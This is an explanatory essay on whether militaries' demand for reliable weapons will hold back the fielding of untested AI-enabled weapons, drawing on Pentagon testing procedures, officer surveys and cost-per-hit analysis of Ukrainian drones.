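# Whether militaries' need for reliable weapons counteracts pressure to field untested AI

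## How weapons are tested and what is in dispute

Test and evaluation is how an armed force finds out whether a new weapon meets its specification and is useful to the people who will fight with it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this harder, while governments want AI-enabled weapons sooner. Security scholars disagree about whether testing will suffer. Some make the reliability argument, that armed forces will test AI properly before putting it into weapons because a commander has little use for a weapon that may not work. Others expect what they call a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals who fear falling behind cut testing to field their systems first, until all of them have accident-prone weapons.

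Some papers make both claims. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, says that militaries have a natural incentive to make sure their equipment works in battle, but warns that competition could lead them to shorten tests, especially just before and during wars. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, likewise finds strong institutional reasons for militaries to field robust systems, but also a danger that they will hurry. Much of the dispute is therefore about which pressure is stronger, and under what conditions.

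### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This definition closely follows the one in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States. A weapon can meet the definition without using AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself, arguably does, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A newer example is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to pick its targets even where jamming cuts off radio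 control.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what its operators allow it to do as well as what it can do. The American company Anduril sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. Used this way, the Altius is semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum in mid-2026 ordered it to review and update the directive within 90 days.

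AI-enabled decision support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans, while humans make the decisions. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) mentions one example, Israel's reported use of AI for targeting in Gaza. The 2023 directive covers only weapons, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fit in the Pentagon's categories.

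### Reliability and failure

Suppose a company wants to sell the US Air Force a small loitering munition. The drone flies to an assigned area, searches it with a camera and dives on any enemy armoured vehicle that its software recognises, without further approval from its operator.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions. If 90 out of 100 of these drones find and hit an enemy vehicle over open farmland on clear summer days, the drone is about 90 per cent reliable under those conditions. That figure does not measure its reliability in snow. Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly when conditions differ from those of its training or testing. A brittle version of the drone might hit nine vehicles in ten in July and one in ten after the first snowfall, without a gradual decline to warn anyone. In 2021, CNAS gave the civilian example of self-driving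 cars, which may be safer than human drivers in some settings but then turn deadly in a situation that a person would handle easily.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A drone that loses its way and crashes in an empty field is a harmless failure, because it only wastes a shot. A dangerous failure hurts the wrong people or triggers escalation, as when a drone dives on an ambulance or on a tank belonging to its own side. The Department of Defense uses a related term, "unintended engagement", for the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

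An autonomous system can escalate a conflict without malfunctioning. In an example from CNAS, soldiers on a disputed border can make sense of an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous system will follow its programming even in situations its programmers didn't anticipate.

A single reliability figure does not show this difference. A drone that crashes in a field ten times in a hundred and one that hits friendly trucks ten times in a hundred would both score 90 per cent. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not to zero, while still meeting the mission's objectives.

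### From the laboratory to the unit

Engineers first train the drone's recognition software in the company's laboratory on labelled pictures of vehicles, then adjust it using a second set and test the finished software on a third. The usual measures appear in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Precision is the share of the software's positive identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

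Suppose the pictures contain 100 armoured vehicles, and the software flags 90 objects, 81 of them correctly. Precision is 81/90, or 90 per cent, and recall is 81/100, or 81 per cent. In the field, the 19 vehicles the software missed would mean wasted flights. The nine objects it flagged wrongly might be buses. The company runs these trials itself, and at this stage either the company or whoever pays for the research can drop the idea.

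Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development begins, because it would choose its own targets and is not one of the mainly defensive types that the directive exempts. They are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that plans for testing exist. If they refuse, the project stops. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

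Developmental testing comes next and shows whether the drone meets its specification. The contractor tests first, followed by independent government testers. The Air Force Test Center, which dates from 1951, does much of this work for the Air Force. One reason for creating it was an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

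Testers fly the drone against stand-in targets on a range and run many more flights in simulation. They measure how camera noise affects recognition, how often parts break, whether the drone stays inside its assigned area and what it does when something goes wrong. Testing each part alone is not enough. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a delay or miscalibration in one component can grow into a serious problem further along.

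The results go to the programme manager, who runs the project for the Air Force, and to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether the programme may enter its next phase. This official can halt the drone at this point. The testers supply evidence and advice but cannot cancel the programme.

In operational testing, ordinary operators use the drone under realistic conditions. People playing the enemy jam its signals, hide vehicles under netting and set out decoys. The Air Force's operational test agency runs the trial and records how often the drone hits the right target, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. The agency also studies whether the operators can predict what the drone will do and whether they notice in time when it goes wrong.

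For AI, the Department of Defense manual also requires testers to keep back a set of data that the developers never see, with some examples unlike those in the training data. Otherwise a drone might score well only because its developers had tuned it to the test.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads an independent office in the Pentagon, approves test plans for the weapons the office oversees and evaluates whether the weapons have met the standard. The milestone decision authority still decides whether to continue or stop. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the office had taken all its public reports off its website, while the Pentagon defended cuts to the office as a way to save money.

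Fielding, the last step, means giving the drone to units for real use. A prototype that a unit takes to war also counts as fielded. Before fielding, the drone needs a second senior approval, from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman. They verify that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that operators are trained to understand the drone's limits, and that engineers can reprogramme it quickly if it behaves in unwanted ways. Here too, a refusal keeps the drone out of service unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review.

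Testing should continue after fielding, because old results could become misleading if an enemy repaints its tanks or the company changes the software. Real programmes are less orderly than this sequence. The Pentagon wants the stages to overlap and testers to supply information continuously, from early research through to software updates that may arrive weekly or even daily. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges a conflict between the speed and quality of testing.

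### Why learned behaviour is harder to test

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and an inspector can read them. Machine-learning software derives its rules from patterns in its training data. An inspector who opened the drone's recognition software would find a very large collection of numbers and no line that defines a tank. Training is also partly random, so training twice on the same data may produce two different models.

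Problems can arise before testing, when engineers write the specification. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without bumping into things. Engineers might write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and that it "shall grasp the tool", but a tool is an object, so the arm cannot meet both requirements. They might instead list the objects to avoid, but no list can include everything that may turn up in the workspace. Or they might drop the requirement as untestable, which leaves the designer with little idea of what to build. A rule for the drone such as "attack only enemy armoured vehicles" raises the same difficulty, because someone must decide what the software should do about a captured tank, a burnt-out one or a tractor under a tarpaulin.

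The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. For many conventional weapons, engineers can use physics to estimate results between two test points. A learned component may have no such model, so a good result in fog and another at dusk do not guarantee a good result in fog at dusk. If twelve factors matter, such as temperature, cloud, sun angle, ground cover and nearby traffic, and each can take ten values, there are 10<sup>12</sup> (a trillion) combinations. The guidebook's estimate for an autonomous system is billions to trillions. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and what they can conclude from that sample depends partly on statistics.

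AI has improved a great deal since 2021, when CNAS described deep learning as a relatively immature technology, but the testing problem remains. The September 2025 guidebook still lists these difficulties, and the Pentagon developmental test office's page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the necessary methods and tools as still emerging.

### Speed of fielding and speed in combat

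Arguments about haste in military AI often confuse how quickly a system enters service with how quickly it acts in combat.

The Pentagon's newest command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, is mainly about fielding. Oliverio reported in September 2026, in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, that it is meant to address an acquisition system that has not kept pace with technological change. In combat, a ship's crew may have too little time to approve each shot at incoming missiles, and Scharre notes that militaries therefore already rely on automation to protect ships, bases and vehicles at close range.

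A military system can be slow to enter service but fast in use, or the reverse. A missile-defence gun might spend ten years in trials and then fire within seconds of detecting a target. Planning software might reach a headquarters a month after its purchase and produce advice that officers debate for hours.

The two kinds of speed also put pressure on different safeguards. A military that wants to field weapons sooner has a reason to shorten its tests, while one that wants to act faster in combat has a reason to take people out of individual decisions, even if the weapon has been thoroughly tested. But removing the operator makes the earlier testing matter more. If the drone's software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, an operator who has to approve each attack has a chance to notice. Without that approval, the Air Force depends on its testers to have found the fault before the drone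 reached a unit.

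## The argument that commanders will insist on testing

The reliability argument gives a reason to expect armed forces to look for such faults before fielding, without anyone forcing them to. Set out step by step, it has five premises:

1. An unreliable weapon is worth little to a commander.
2. Military decision-makers know when a system is unreliable.
3. Testing can reveal how reliable a system is.
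4. People who want reliable weapons can hold up fielding until they get them.
5. The wish for reliability outweighs the fear of falling behind a rival and the need to act fast in combat.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. Suppose the software in the Air Force's loitering munition mistakes buses for armoured vehicles in fog. The Air Force will catch this before fielding only if its commanders care about hitting buses, someone suspects a problem, a test can expose it, and an official who has seen the results can delay the munition. That official must also keep delaying it even if a rival fields a similar weapon or a war begins. This section presents the evidence for the argument and then examines the second premise. Later sections examine the other four.

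### Horowitz's version of the argument

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) gives the clearest recent statement of the argument that commanders will insist on testing. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2022 to 2024 he directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons.

Horowitz is responding to writers who fear that nuclear-armed states will hand dangerous tasks to AI, such as deciding whether an enemy has launched missiles. He asks why a military would want to automate that task completely. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and systems with serious safety flaws do not, by definition, work well. Modern militaries also test their equipment strictly. In the American military, a key obstacle to adopting critical systems that contain AI is the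 fear that nobody can fully validate them.

Horowitz considers the objection that militaries already use computer networks they know have security holes. He replies that such a network works well until somebody hacks it, whereas an algorithm may fail with no enemy involved, because its training data were inadequate or because someone used it for the wrong task. A military therefore has more reason to hesitate over the algorithm.

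Horowitz also argues that leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates, and that militaries like to have full control over their weapons, especially those that can kill on a vast scale. He concludes that they have strong incentives not to delegate full control to machines, and to train the people who watch for missile attacks not to trust the machines too much.

This argument depends much on the words "by definition", which fit some flaws better than others. A drone that often crashes plainly does not work. But a commander who is losing a war might say that a drone works even if it hits a bus for every nine enemy vehicles it destroys, which is a grave safety flaw.

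Horowitz also does not think that the wish for reliability always prevails. He expects the danger to depend on how fast AI improves. If it improves quickly, accidents become less likely. If it improves very slowly, militaries will see that it is not ready and will not deploy it. He thinks the risk is greatest in between, when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy algorithms that still have serious safety problems. Scharre warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that rivalry could add to the pressure to deploy.

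### Nuclear weapons

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a single false alarm could start a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Commanders would find it hard to trust an AI system in the same job. There is no large record of real nuclear attacks to train it on, as Horowitz points out, so engineers would have to use simulated ones.

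The stated policies of several nuclear powers fit this reasoning. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China have also said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control these weapons. The United States also decided against an uncrewed version of the B-21, its new nuclear-capable bomber. In 2016, Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said, "I like the man in the loop," citing the plane's nuclear mission in particular.

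Horowitz admits that Russia is a large exception. In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon and could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast. Observers dispute how close it is to deployment, and even whether it exists. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

His explanation is that even with nuclear weapons, a government's demand for reliability depends on how threatened it feels, both from abroad and at home. A state confident it could strike back after a nuclear attack has little reason to risk using AI. A state that doubts it could may accept a less reliable system in return for speed or endurance. Horowitz suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted. Autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may also prefer machines.

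The American choices are also better evidence of a wish for control than for testing. By putting a crew in the B-21, the Air Force avoids having to prove that software can be trusted with a nuclear weapon. It does not have that option with a small drone that must keep working after jamming cuts its radio link.

### Whether slow adoption shows care

A military that insisted on reliable AI would adopt it slowly, and in many areas the United States has. The most detailed account is by Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces, industry and universities, and sorted the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups:

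- technical problems
- cultural inertia
- bureaucratic processes
- political obstacles
- industrial challenges
- testing and evaluation requirements
- the difficulty of integrating drones into units
- the need for human decisions during missions

Only some of these cases involve reliability, and the clearest come from the people who were supposed to use the systems. In 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, the captain of a warship put off an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the AI in combat. Army helicopter units began leaving their Shadow surveillance drones behind when they deployed to war, and one company commander said they had more reliable alternatives there. In Ukraine, which trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, fully autonomous drones have yet to spread because human pilots still outperform them.

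Other delays have nothing to do with caution. The Army took twelve years to replace its physical fitness test. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucratic hurdles. Despite the delay, the main drone the programme bought had not been tested enough to cope with jamming in Ukraine.

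Other researchers describe obstacles that are mostly bureaucratic. CNAS (2020) reported a 2019 RAND Corporation finding that resistance to change, workers' fear of losing their value to the organisation and a general lack of trust in the technology held back AI. Only the lack of trust resembles concern about reliability. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that moving the Pentagon's AI leadership into its research office would create new bureaucratic barriers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies noted in *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* that Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks, while many Pentagon offices struggle to do so with far more time and money.

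If militaries are slow to field AI out of care rather than bureaucracy, they should move more slowly where mistakes would do more harm. The evidence is mixed. Steckler finds that AI is spreading faster in intelligence and decision support than in autonomous drones, as one would expect if commanders were protecting human control. But decision support can also get people killed. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to detect objects in video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year, according to Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline*. In 2026 the system that grew out of it sped up targeting in the war with Iran, where US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Project Maven had senior sponsors and its own funding, which seem to have affected its pace at least as much as the danger of a mistake did.

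Slow adoption in general is therefore poor evidence for the reliability argument. The warship captain and the helicopter units are better evidence because they turned down particular systems they doubted. However, they did so after the military had bought the systems and offered them for use. Refusals like these limit the harm a bad system can do, but they do not make anyone test it before fielding.

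A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, predicts more such refusals. The Pentagon wants to deploy new AI models within 30 days, which leaves less time to evaluate them. The article argues that operators will learn not to trust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and will then bypass it. But it also warns that models that give articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may make operators too deferential. Operators could defer to a model until its first bad mistake, then start bypassing it.

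### Officers' trust in AI

Surveys give more direct evidence of what officers want. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read descriptions of nine imaginary AI systems used in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the systems, including their precision, their autonomy, the number of civilians killed and which other countries used them. The officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

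| Feature of the AI system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision (the lowest level offered) | 0.59 |
| Some human control | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers cared about precision, and even more about civilian deaths. One officer wrote, about strike weapons for which no human is accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." Lushenko had expected officers to trust a system more if a rival such as China also used it, but this made no difference.

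These results favour the reliability argument, but the evidence is limited. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and cautions that it does not represent the US military. Survey answers also might not predict officers' decisions, since officers might want more tests of a system they trust or follow orders to field one they distrust.

In November 2023 Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers, and their answers were less reassuring. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a higher rate of misidentified targets, particularly if the system contributed a great deal to the mission. A commander who reasons like this will still see value in an unreliable weapon.

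Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was, but real commanders have to find this out. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied how people respond to information about testing in *What is Human in Judgment?* They ran an online exercise in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

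The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The description made almost no difference to a comparison group of 702 people of similar age and education from the general public in nine countries.

Future officers evidently give weight to testing. But the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The cadets were responding to a claim that someone had tested the system, which a contractor in a hurry could also make after a few easy trials.

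### Whether decision-makers know that a system is unreliable

People will demand tests only if they suspect a system might fail. Horowitz offers a three-stage model of how beliefs about a technology compare with its actual performance.

At first, people believe the hype and think the technology works better than it does. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period, after people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. One of his examples is the Patriot air-defence system in 2003, when false confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly attacks on friendly forces.

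Disappointment or accidents then cause a trust gap, in which people trust the technology less than they should even though it has improved. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns, although faster breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. Finally, as people gain knowledge and experience, their beliefs come to match the technology's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

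To use invented figures to illustrate what this means for testing, suppose a commander wants the loitering munition to be at least 80 per cent reliable.

| Stage | Reliability the commander expects | Real reliability | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 90% | 60% | The commander sees little need for more tests and accepts a bad drone |
| Trust gap | 60% | 85% | The commander demands more tests or refuses a good drone |
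| Calibration | 85% | 85% | The commander accepts a good drone and asks for tests that suit the risk |

The demand for testing depends on the expected figure, so it is weakest in the first stage, when the drone needs testing most. Horowitz says that countries in a trust gap are unlikely to deploy AI without strong checks on its reliability, and that the first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. His model therefore limits his own argument, because militaries may want their systems to work and wrongly believe that they do.

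The model is only a sketch, and Horowitz notes several complications. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. An early accident can turn an organisation against a technology altogether. Early overconfidence also does less harm if the technology disappoints people before anyone fields it. Slightly too much distrust may even be useful in a job such as missile warning.

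A bigger complication is that people in the same military can differ in how much they trust AI. In 2026 the White House wanted the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, while Steckler found commanders and units who doubted particular systems. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were especially prone to trust it too much. Schneider, introducing an interview with Horowitz in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, said the real risks had less to do with killer drones than with generals who over-trust their dashboards. If the senior people who approve a system are more confident in it than the people who use it, the users' doubts may never reach anyone who can order more tests.

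Training may help. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the general public. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, although the measure counted everyone who kept their first answer, whatever their reason.

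The comparison has weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did and before most people had used AI chatbots. The experiment could not show whether cadets would overlook a danger because a machine had failed to warn them, and no participant had to judge whether a system was ready for war.

Better technology can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As a system improves, its users check it less and so are less likely to notice its remaining faults. Software that does well when tested alone may therefore do worse when used by people who trust it too much. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues against judging reliability by the weapon alone. Pfaff (2026),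 in *From Reliability to Fit*, wants militaries to pay more attention to how well people and AI work together.

Even when someone knows about a fault, the people who could act on it may not hear about it. The Army paired its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for more than a decade and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the project. According to Steckler, it quickly became clear that the pairing did not make units more effective. Yet the Army kept the programme until 2025 and was still publishing papers praising it in 2024. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success, and a lack of ways for junior leaders to raise concerns. Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

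Wood (2023) explains in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* how this can also happen during development. In 2007, a software fault caused a flight of F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Wood suggests that a manufacturer that knew of such a fault, and expected to be punished for admitting it, could keep the planes away from the date line during trials. Wood argues that punishing failure leads teams to hide errors rather than reduce them.

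Programme reviews can hide problems even when no one is dishonest. War on the Rocks (2025) described a tendency at the Pentagon to favour what is easiest to measure and defend in a review over what matters in combat. Its examples include radios that passed every laboratory test but overheated in the field.

Decision-makers are most likely to know about frequent, obvious failures. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that the troops were not worried about the risk of fielding faulty technology: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That can work for a cheap drone that keeps crashing, because its operators notice the problem within days and lose little.

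The argument is much weaker for rare, dangerous failures. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 200 flights. A unit that flies it 50 times has about a 78 per cent chance of never seeing this. If the drone is out of radio contact when it hits a bus by mistake, the unit may record the flight as a success.

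## How reliable a weapon must be to be worth using

The first premise of the reliability argument is that an unreliable weapon is worth little to a commander. Exactly how much it is worth depends on its price, how many the unit has, what else could do the job, and who suffers when it fails.

### Price, numbers and alternatives

Compare two weapons, using invented figures for illustration. A small attack drone costs $1,000 and hits its target 20 per cent of the time. A guided missile costs $150,000 and hits 90 per cent of the time. The average cost of a hit is the price divided by the probability of hitting:

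- Drone: $1,000 / 0.2 = $5,000 per hit
- Missile: $150,000 / 0.9 = about $167,000 per hit

The drone fails four times out of five, yet its hits cost about a thirtieth as much as the missile's.

A commander who needs to be fairly sure of destroying a particular vehicle can send several drones. The chance that *n* drones all miss is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>, so ten drones have an 89 per cent chance of at least one hit and eleven have a 91 per cent chance. Eleven drones together are about as reliable as one missile and cost $11,000.

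This calculation assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently. Suppose instead that the enemy jams the area half the time, no drone gets through the jamming, and 40 per cent hit when the jammer is off. The average hit rate is still 20 per cent, but eleven drones now have only about a 50 per cent chance of scoring at least one hit, because they all fail when the jammer is on. Brittle software causes the same problem, since eleven copies will probably make the same mistake in the same fog. Buying more drones makes up for random failures much better than for shared ones, so even a commander with thousands of cheap drones has a reason to want software faults found.

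Repeated attempts also take time. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer through goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. In the best conditions, a strike took about 15 minutes from the first request, while a trained mortar crew can fire in under five. If one drone in five hits, a team flying one at a time would need 75 minutes on average for each hit, and the target may have left by then.

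The mortar was often cheaper too. Each drone sortie used about $500 of equipment, while a mortar shell cost less than $100. Most of the team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, and fewer than one sortie in ten achieved something only an FPV drone could do. If only those sorties count as successes, each success cost more than $5,000.

Jajcay attributes this waste to commanders using drones because they were available and someone else was paying for them. Commanders sometimes insisted on a flight even when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. This is a problem for the reliability argument, because a commander may tolerate harmless failures if another part of the army pays for the drones.

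At long range, unreliability can make a cheap weapon expensive. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, found that when Ukraine attacks well-defended targets in Russia, about ten out of 100 to 150 drones arrive, and their small warheads often do little damage (Euromaidan Press, 2025). The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so each arrival costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million, more than a hit with the missile in the example.

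Ukraine launches them anyway, partly because it has few alternatives. RUSI's Justin Bronk, whose paper the UK Defence Journal summarised, says that necessity drove Ukraine's mass use of drones and that Western forces should not copy it. A commander with no missiles has to compare the drone with doing nothing, and will use it whenever destroying the target is worth more than the cost of a hit. An armoured vehicle is worth far more than the $5,000 a hit costs.

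Some drones are useful even when they fail, because shooting them down can cost the defender more than the drone is worth. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy notes that using a Patriot missile against a $35,000 Russian attack drone is a poor trade for the defender. Ukraine responded by building interceptor drones for $1,000 to $5,000 each, whereas air-defence missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

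### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukrainian sources usually put the effectiveness of FPV drones at between 20 and 50 per cent, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026), which warns that the data are fragmentary. Jajcay tracked one team's sorties in 2024 and 2025. In 43 per cent of them, the drone reached the right target and exploded. In 31 per cent, enemy jamming brought the drone down, and in about 10 per cent, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed. Other drones' signals and Ukraine's own jammers each caused about 3 per cent to fail. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if the count includes missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming.

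AI terminal guidance is meant to counter the jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and software tracks it and steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if the radio link fails. A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person has selected the target.

The reported gains are large. After interviewing Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation lets units use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) describes a guidance module that costs about $70, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, and gives preliminary results from one brigade.

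| Source | Drones | Reported hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small Wars Journal | FPV drones in general | 20–50% |
| Jajcay | One team, sorties flown | 43% |
| Jajcay | Same team, including missions turned down | 20–30% |
| CSIS | Without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| CSIS | With autonomous navigation | 70–80% |
| DroneXL | One brigade, before the $70 module | 20% |
| DroneXL | Same brigade, with the module | 80% |

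If the brigade's result held for the $1,000 drone in the example, the module would cut the cost of a hit from $5,000 to about $1,340.

These figures deserve some caution, partly because some of the people CSIS interviewed make the equipment. CSIS says autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own ranges imply three and a half to eight times. It also notes that the guidance is not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

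Users have also been less enthusiastic. A drone operator called Bohdan told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with moving vehicles. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company and used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, said in the same article that fibre-optic cable was far more effective. A drone that trails a cable back to its pilot needs no radio link, so the enemy cannot jam it.

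Cable, however, snags on trees, reduces the weight of explosives a drone can carry, and in Jajcay's time roughly doubled a drone's price. At double the price, cable lowers the cost per hit only if it more than doubles the hit rate. Ukraine's National Guard evidently finds it worthwhile, since *20% to 70%* (Vivdych 2026) reports that cable-guided models now make up 70 per cent of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

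AI guidance has also come into large-scale use, on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range drones in 2026, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Axe thinks it has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay encountered.

This evidence partly supports the first premise. Ukrainian units care about reliability and will pay for more of it, but they have used drones on a huge scale despite a 20 per cent hit rate. Molloy credits small drones with 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment. The popularity of cable-controlled drones also shows that an army can get more reliable weapons by avoiding AI instead of testing it better.

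Hit rates also don't measure how much harm misses do. In every kind of failure that Jajcay counted, the team lost a drone and some time. The tally has no category for drones that hit the wrong people.

### Adding the cost of dangerous failures

The cost-per-hit calculation can include dangerous failures. Let *c* be the price of a launch, *p* the probability of a hit and *h* the probability of a dangerous failure. Let *H* be the harm that such a failure does, in dollars, and *s* the share of that harm that the commander counts as a cost. The cost of a hit, as the commander sees it, is then:

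(*c* + *s* × *h* × *H*) / *p*

The commander ignores the harm if *s* is 0 and weighs it as heavily as the army's own money if *s* is 1. Putting a price on deaths is only a way to compare the two weapons, and the argument does not depend on the exact price.

Suppose a dangerous failure does $20 million of harm and happens in 1 per cent of drone launches and 0.1 per cent of missile launches (these rates are also invented). The expected harm is $200,000 for each drone launched, which is 200 times the drone's price, and $20,000 for each missile.

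| Share of harm counted (*s*) | Drone, cost per hit | Missile, cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $167,000 |
| 10% | $105,000 | $169,000 |
| 17% | $175,000 | $170,000 |
| 50% | $505,000 | $178,000 |
| 100% | $1,005,000 | $189,000 |

The drone looks cheaper to any commander who counts less than about 17 per cent of the harm. When the harm to everyone affected is counted, it costs more than five times as much as the missile. A commander who picks the drone may be right about how often it fails, but most of the damage falls on others.

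The 17 per cent figure depends on the assumptions. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even share is roughly $3.3 million divided by *H*, the harm done by a dangerous failure. If that harm were $100 million, a commander who counted just over 3 per cent of it would prefer the missile. If it were less than $3.3 million, even a commander who counted all of it would prefer the drone. This helps explain why the reliability argument is most convincing for nuclear command, where one failure could do so much harm that counting even a tiny share of it is enough to favour the more reliable system.

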